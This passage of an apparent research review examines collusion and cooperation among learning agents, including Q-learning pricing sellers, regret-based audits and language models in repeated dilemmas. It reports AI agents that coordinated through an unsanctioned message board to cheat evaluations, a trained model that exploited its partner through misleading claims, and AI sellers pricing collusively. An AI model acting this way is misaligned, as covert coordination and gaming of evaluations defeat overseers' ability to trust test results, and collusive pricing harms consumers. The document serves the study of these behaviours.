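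2. For a price the algorithm had no chance of charging, assume that it would have sold as much as the nearest lower price in use. This makes the seller's regret look as high as the data allow.
3. Calculate the regret for every production cost the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest figure.
4. Add a margin for sampling error, and pass the seller if the total is below a threshold.

The third step lets some high-priced sellers pass. Hartline and colleagues simulated a million rounds between two memoryless Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The learners mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable equilibrium prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, because a seller with higher costs gains less from cutting its price. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would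 fail if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market.

The audit can also fail a seller that isn't colluding, because a poor algorithm can have high regret on its own. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable for a legal rule, since good algorithms are easy to obtain. But a researcher who wants to know why payoffs are high can't use a failed audit to distinguish punishment from poor learning.

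The amount of data is another obstacle. Guaranteeing a correct verdict on these Q-learners with 95 percent confidence would take more than 100 trillion rounds by the paper's formula, because the learners rarely try most of their prices. The formula covers the worst case, and Hartline and colleagues leave improving it as an open problem.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that forbidding algorithms from exchanging information in any form would conflict with good learning. For a broad class of algorithms, they construct games in which a learner with vanishing calibrated regret can't avoid generating useful information through the pattern of play. Correlated moves between two learners are therefore not enough to show that they share a hidden channel.

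### Would a designer switch algorithms?

The best-response gain is computed against a frozen partner, so it doesn't measure how well an agent would do against a partner that keeps learning. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, treat the choice of algorithm as a game. Each designer submits a learning algorithm and receives the long-run average payoff of the agent that uses it. The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither designer could gain by submitting a different one.

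Clifton and Riché built an agent called learning tit-for-tat to guard against exploitation. It learns to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and tests whether its partner's actions fit the same goal. If they don't, it spends one episode minimising the partner's reward. They also built an exploiter that simulates this test and defects only when it expects to escape detection. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, over ten runs each, the exploiter ended up cooperating. However, a different exploiter might succeed, and because learning tit-for-tat observes its partner's rewards, this isn't cooperation without a shared reward.

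The fixed-distribution seller is a stronger example of a learning equilibrium. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner with vanishing calibrated regret and a rival with a suitable fixed distribution are approximately in equilibrium, even if each designer can choose from all possible algorithms. The gain per round that either could get by switching algorithms shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. High prices can therefore pass this test without punishment or a failure to optimise.

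Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, study the choice facing designers who already have trained agents. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers in a 15-price market like Calvano and colleagues', then sorted the policies by how well they did with their training partner and against a best-responding rival. Some policies colluded with their partner but were easy to exploit, some did well in both cases, and some hardly colluded at all. A designer had ten options in all, and could either choose one of these types and how fast it should keep learning, or start from random values.

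The researchers drew policies for each option and played them against policies from other training runs for 10,000 rounds. They then looked for equilibria in the table of average payoffs. When both sellers had a cost of 1, both designers chose an exploitable policy with the fastest learning rate in one equilibrium. Profits reached about 70 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, compared with more than 80 percent for sellers that had trained together. In another equilibrium, designers mixed exploitable and robust policies, and profits reached about 50 percent of the way. An exploitable policy can therefore be a sensible choice if it adapts quickly enough to limit its losses.

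Collusion depended heavily on the sellers' costs. It fell when both sellers' costs were 0.8, because undercutting became more attractive. When one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion no longer persisted. The lower-cost seller chose policies that hardly colluded, and its rival mostly chose robust ones. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits even with more unequal costs, but their sellers used identical learning settings. Collusion also fell when designers started with low value estimates, as if the rival were unlikely to cooperate, because this shifted the equilibrium towards robust policies.

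An equilibrium among ten options doesn't rule out an eleventh that exploits them. Luo and colleagues found such a case when they repeated the experiment with upper confidence bound (UCB) sellers, which favour prices they have tried less often. These sellers colluded more than the Q-learners. But when the researchers added a Q-learner that started from random values, it became part of the equilibrium because it was a best response to most of the UCB options. Among the Q-learning options, this learner had been one of the weaker choices, and most of the trained policies could exploit it.

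## What changes when the agents are language models?

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Its training text will have included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and price wars, so it may already tend to cooperate before the first round. A Q-learner with arbitrary starting values has had no such training. When two language models cooperate, they may be repeating behavior learned in training instead of responding to each other.

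In some experiments, researchers only prompt the models, giving each one the rules, its goal and a record of past rounds as text while its weights stay fixed. In others, they train the models with reinforcement learning, using each model's own payoff in the game as its reward. Only the second kind of experiment shows what training on individual payoffs produces.

Prompted models can still adapt within a game. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that models eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they infer their partners' strategies from past rounds and give the true strategies some weight from the start. This holds even if each model has to learn its payoffs from its own results. The theorem doesn't predict which of the repeated dilemma's many equilibria the models will reach.

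### A habit attached to two words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four prompted models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The three larger models cooperated in every round, while the smallest almost always defected. The researchers then changed the wording but kept the incentives the same. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, in percent.

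| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Game not named | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Not named, payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The larger models' perfect cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". If they had been choosing based on the payoffs, renaming the actions would not have changed their play. Without those words, they cooperated at rates not far from what random moves would give, which isn't evidence of skilled self-interested play either. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral names, the larger models cooperated in 0 to 39 percent of rounds.

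To find where the habit arises, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos estimated the probability of each word after each of the smallest model's 32 layers. Defecting was more likely through about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 95 percent near the end and fell to 39 percent in the final layer. With neutral names, the late jump disappeared. By adjusting a single internal direction at one layer, they could move the probability of cooperating from 0 to about 93 percent. They also found the pattern in the model before instruction tuning, so the habit probably comes at least partly from the original training text.

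They intervened only in the smallest model, which normally defects. They extend the explanation to larger models by arguing that the final layer's leaning matches how each model plays when it reasons step by step. Their own results contradict this. Llama 70B had the strongest final leaning towards cooperation, 82 percent, but defected almost every time when it reasoned first. The causal evidence is therefore good only for the smallest model, and it remains uncertain why the larger ones cooperate.

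### One round, many rounds and the last round

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation among six prompted models. The models played four dilemmas in every possible match-up, three times each, and were told to maximise their own points. The scores below are on the scale from universal defection to full cooperation. The last column shows a simulated population in which higher-scoring models became more common.

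| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None, one round only | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their past moves | 0.32 | not tested |
| The same, plus the records of their past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| A mediator that can play for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

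Mediators and contracts worked best, but both are forms of agreement, so repeated play is the relevant case for implicit cooperation. In a single round, five of the models almost always defected and only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time, so a general habit of cooperating can't explain the score of 0.59. The models might still be recognising a repeated dilemma and applying strategies from their training text.

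Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play worked about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger needs a chance of only (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2, so all three settings can support cooperation. The similar results therefore don't show that the models ignored the future. Testing a chance of 0.3 would be more informative, because full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

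In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how the prospect of future play affects cooperation. They showed models from seven families the same scripted records of past play, then told them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99 percent chance of another. In a public goods game, the models contributed 73.7 percent of the time in the last round and 73.2 percent when another round was likely. Contributing in the last round always lowers a player's own payoff, so the prospect of future reward can't explain most of these contributions. In a game about sharing a limited resource, however, the prospect of more rounds raised the rate of restraint from 44 to 59 percent.

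The study also compared three stages of each family's training: the original model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds together. In a donation game where the models could see the last 40 rounds, the original models gave about 54 percent of the time, however large the benefit to the others. The later versions gave 9 to 16 percent of the time. Giving about half the time regardless of the benefit looks more like random choice than generosity, so the drop isn't clear evidence that later training removed a cooperative habit.

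The amount of visible history mattered too. Across six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 points in the second version and 11 in the third. Testing only one history length could therefore give a misleading comparison between models.

### Sellers from different model families

Pricing experiments can show whether a model's tendency to cooperate persists when it interacts with other developers' models. Arslan and colleagues used a value table to set prices in their markets, but Lee let language models choose them in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Each market had four sellers, 200 rounds and no communication, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The models were each developer's cheapest, run with minimal reasoning. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

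| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The four GPT sellers charged the highest prices but had the lowest profit index, because they priced so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers. A researcher looking only at profits could mistake their low profits for a sign of fierce competition.

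Much of the difference between models was present before the sellers interacted. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Copies of one model therefore start at the same price without exchanging a message, much as agents with a shared value table would. Sellers in a real market might also use the same model, so this link isn't necessarily an artefact of the experiment. But it means that high prices alone are not evidence that the models learned to collude.

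The sellers also didn't reliably punish price cuts. A seller that undercut to 1.50 while its rivals charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. After round 30, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. Lee observed undercuts as they happened instead of forcing them, so these figures don't rule out a delayed response.

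Mixing families didn't consistently lower profits. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model did worse than expected from the models in it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the seven mixed markets tested. Prices settled in at least 14 of 20 runs in every combination without GPT, but in at most five of 20 in every combination that included it.

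Pairing models of different origin had a clearer effect in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's games. The larger models cooperated fully with one another, even across families. Every pairing with Llama 8B, which defected, fell to almost complete mutual defection, so the larger models' cooperation depended on their partner.

### Training on each model's own payoff

Reinforcement learning can reduce a language model's initial tendency to cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the actions A and B and left out the game's name. All the models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their earnings drifted towards it as they trained on their own payoffs. A researcher who measured cooperation early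 in training would have mistaken the models' existing tendency to cooperate for an effect of the game.

One network played both sides in that experiment. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two small Gemma models separately. In all five runs, both models ended up at 1.00 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. With only five runs, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on how often such training produces cooperation is still about 45 percent.

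Garcia Segura and colleagues let one model optimise its payoff across several of its partner's updates. That model earned 3.96 per round and its partner earned 0.10, which is nearly complete exploitation.

Despite these results, language models may still be able to learn to cooperate from their own payoffs, since small sequence models have done so when they trained with varied partners. But some variety isn't always enough. Piche and colleagues also trained models against stored older versions of themselves, and all three runs in each game still ended in greedy play.

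The agents did learn to cooperate when trained with Advantage Alignment, but that method needs the partner's payoff information during training, and two of eight runs still ended in greedy play.

Piche and colleagues also ran a retraining test in which new models, each trained on its own payoff, played against frozen agents. A model trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because it couldn't earn more by exploiting that agent. A model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without Advantage Alignment training, learned to take most of the gains, partly by making misleading claims about the game. GPT-OSS-120B's willingness to cooperate therefore didn't show that its strategy was stable.

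### Can group rewards leave a lasting habit?

If earlier training rewarded a group's success, agents might keep helping each other in tasks that reward them separately. This possibility became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI agents working on separate test tasks coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the report describes agents that put the group's objectives above their individual goals.

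One conjecture is that the agents had previously trained on a shared reward. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the number of tasks the group solves. One agent has a 40 percent chance of solving its task, but could give it up and use the time to raise each of the other four agents' chances by 15 percentage points. The group's expected total would change by −0.4 + 4 × 0.15 = +0.2, so training on the shared reward would favour the sacrifice. An agent that learned this habit might do the same in a test where it loses 0.4 in expected reward and gains nothing.

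OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the unprompted collaboration to training with a tool that lets agents communicate, in settings where working together was useful, but no experiment has established this as the cause. Training agents to communicate is different from giving them a common reward. The agents might also have learned to follow instructions from whichever agent was coordinating the work, and made sacrifices because another agent told them to.

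These explanations predict different behavior. If the habit comes from shared rewards, agents should sacrifice more when they expect the group to gain more, even without instructions. If it comes from following instructions, they should comply even when the benefit is small. To test this directly, researchers could train matched copies of one model, some on individual rewards and some on group rewards, then give them all new tasks with individual scoring. They would separately vary how much the group benefits and whether the agents receive an instruction.

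The closest measured result comes from a game in which Piche and colleagues' models split ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the roles vary. Two greedy players average 27.5 each, but they would average 50 if every coin went to the player who values it more. Models trained on the sum of both payoffs averaged 49.9 with each other. When paired with models trained only on their own payoffs, they earned 17.5 and the greedy models earned 50.6. They kept giving coins away to a new kind of partner even though they earned much less, but this experiment doesn't show that they would do the same in a different task.

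### Copies that learned to defect

Training can also push models the other way, even when their partner is a copy. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played one-round dilemmas, knowing that the other player was the same model with the same prompt. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

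In this game, causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. But evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because a copy that cooperates has evidence that the other will too.

The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, graded each by the average points it would earn against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator scores (7 − 8) / 15 = −0.07 and a defector scores 16 / 15 = 1.07. The average is 0.5, so training discourages cooperation. If all 16 cooperate, they all score 1 and nothing changes. The method therefore never rewards the model for its copies' tendency to choose alike.

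After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers changed from the evidential to the causal view and only two changed the other way. Training therefore affected how the model discussed decision theory in the abstract as well as how it played. The researchers caution that they designed the environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training.

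The grading rule matters more here than the presence of a copy. If the researchers had graded each answer on both players' points, cooperating would have scored exactly 1 point more than defecting whatever the copy did, so training would have encouraged cooperation. Whether that would also have changed the model's views on decision theory is unknown.

### Separating old habits from new learning

Five controls help show whether cooperation comes from earlier training or from the game itself.

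| Control | Result that points to earlier training |
|---|---|
| Measure play before training on the game | Cooperation was already as high |
| Rename the actions and change the story | Cooperation disappears although the payoffs are the same |
| Play one round, or announce the last | Models cooperate just as often |
| Use several model families | Only some families cooperate under the same conditions |
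| Pair models of different origin | Models cooperate only within their own family |

Researchers should check for falls in cooperation as well as rises when they compare a model's play before and after training. A model whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.6 still earns well above the Nash payoff, but training has made it less cooperative.

New names can introduce bias. Garcia Segura and colleagues could set a model's starting rate of cooperation at roughly 25, 50 or 75 percent by choosing different labels for the same two actions. Researchers should therefore draw the names and their order at random in each run. If a model trains with only one pair of names, a failure with new names might also mean that the model learned a new rule but tied it to the old names.

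One-round games provide a baseline but can't replace repeated ones. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, the models with the most training contributed 8.6 percentage points more than the middle versions in a single round, but 0.8 points less over repeated play.

The number of model families tested limits how far a result generalises. Running one model 100 times samples its random choices repeatedly but its training only once, so a claim about language models in general needs many families. If an intervention had no consistent effect, seven independent families would all move in the same direction only about 1.6 percent of the time. Real families often learn from overlapping text, which makes such agreement more likely than that.

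For models trained on the game, researchers should rematch each model with a partner from another training run of the same model family and with a partner from a different family. If cooperation fails with both, the original pair had probably learned a private convention. If it fails only with the partner from a different family, it more likely depended on the background that models in the same family share.
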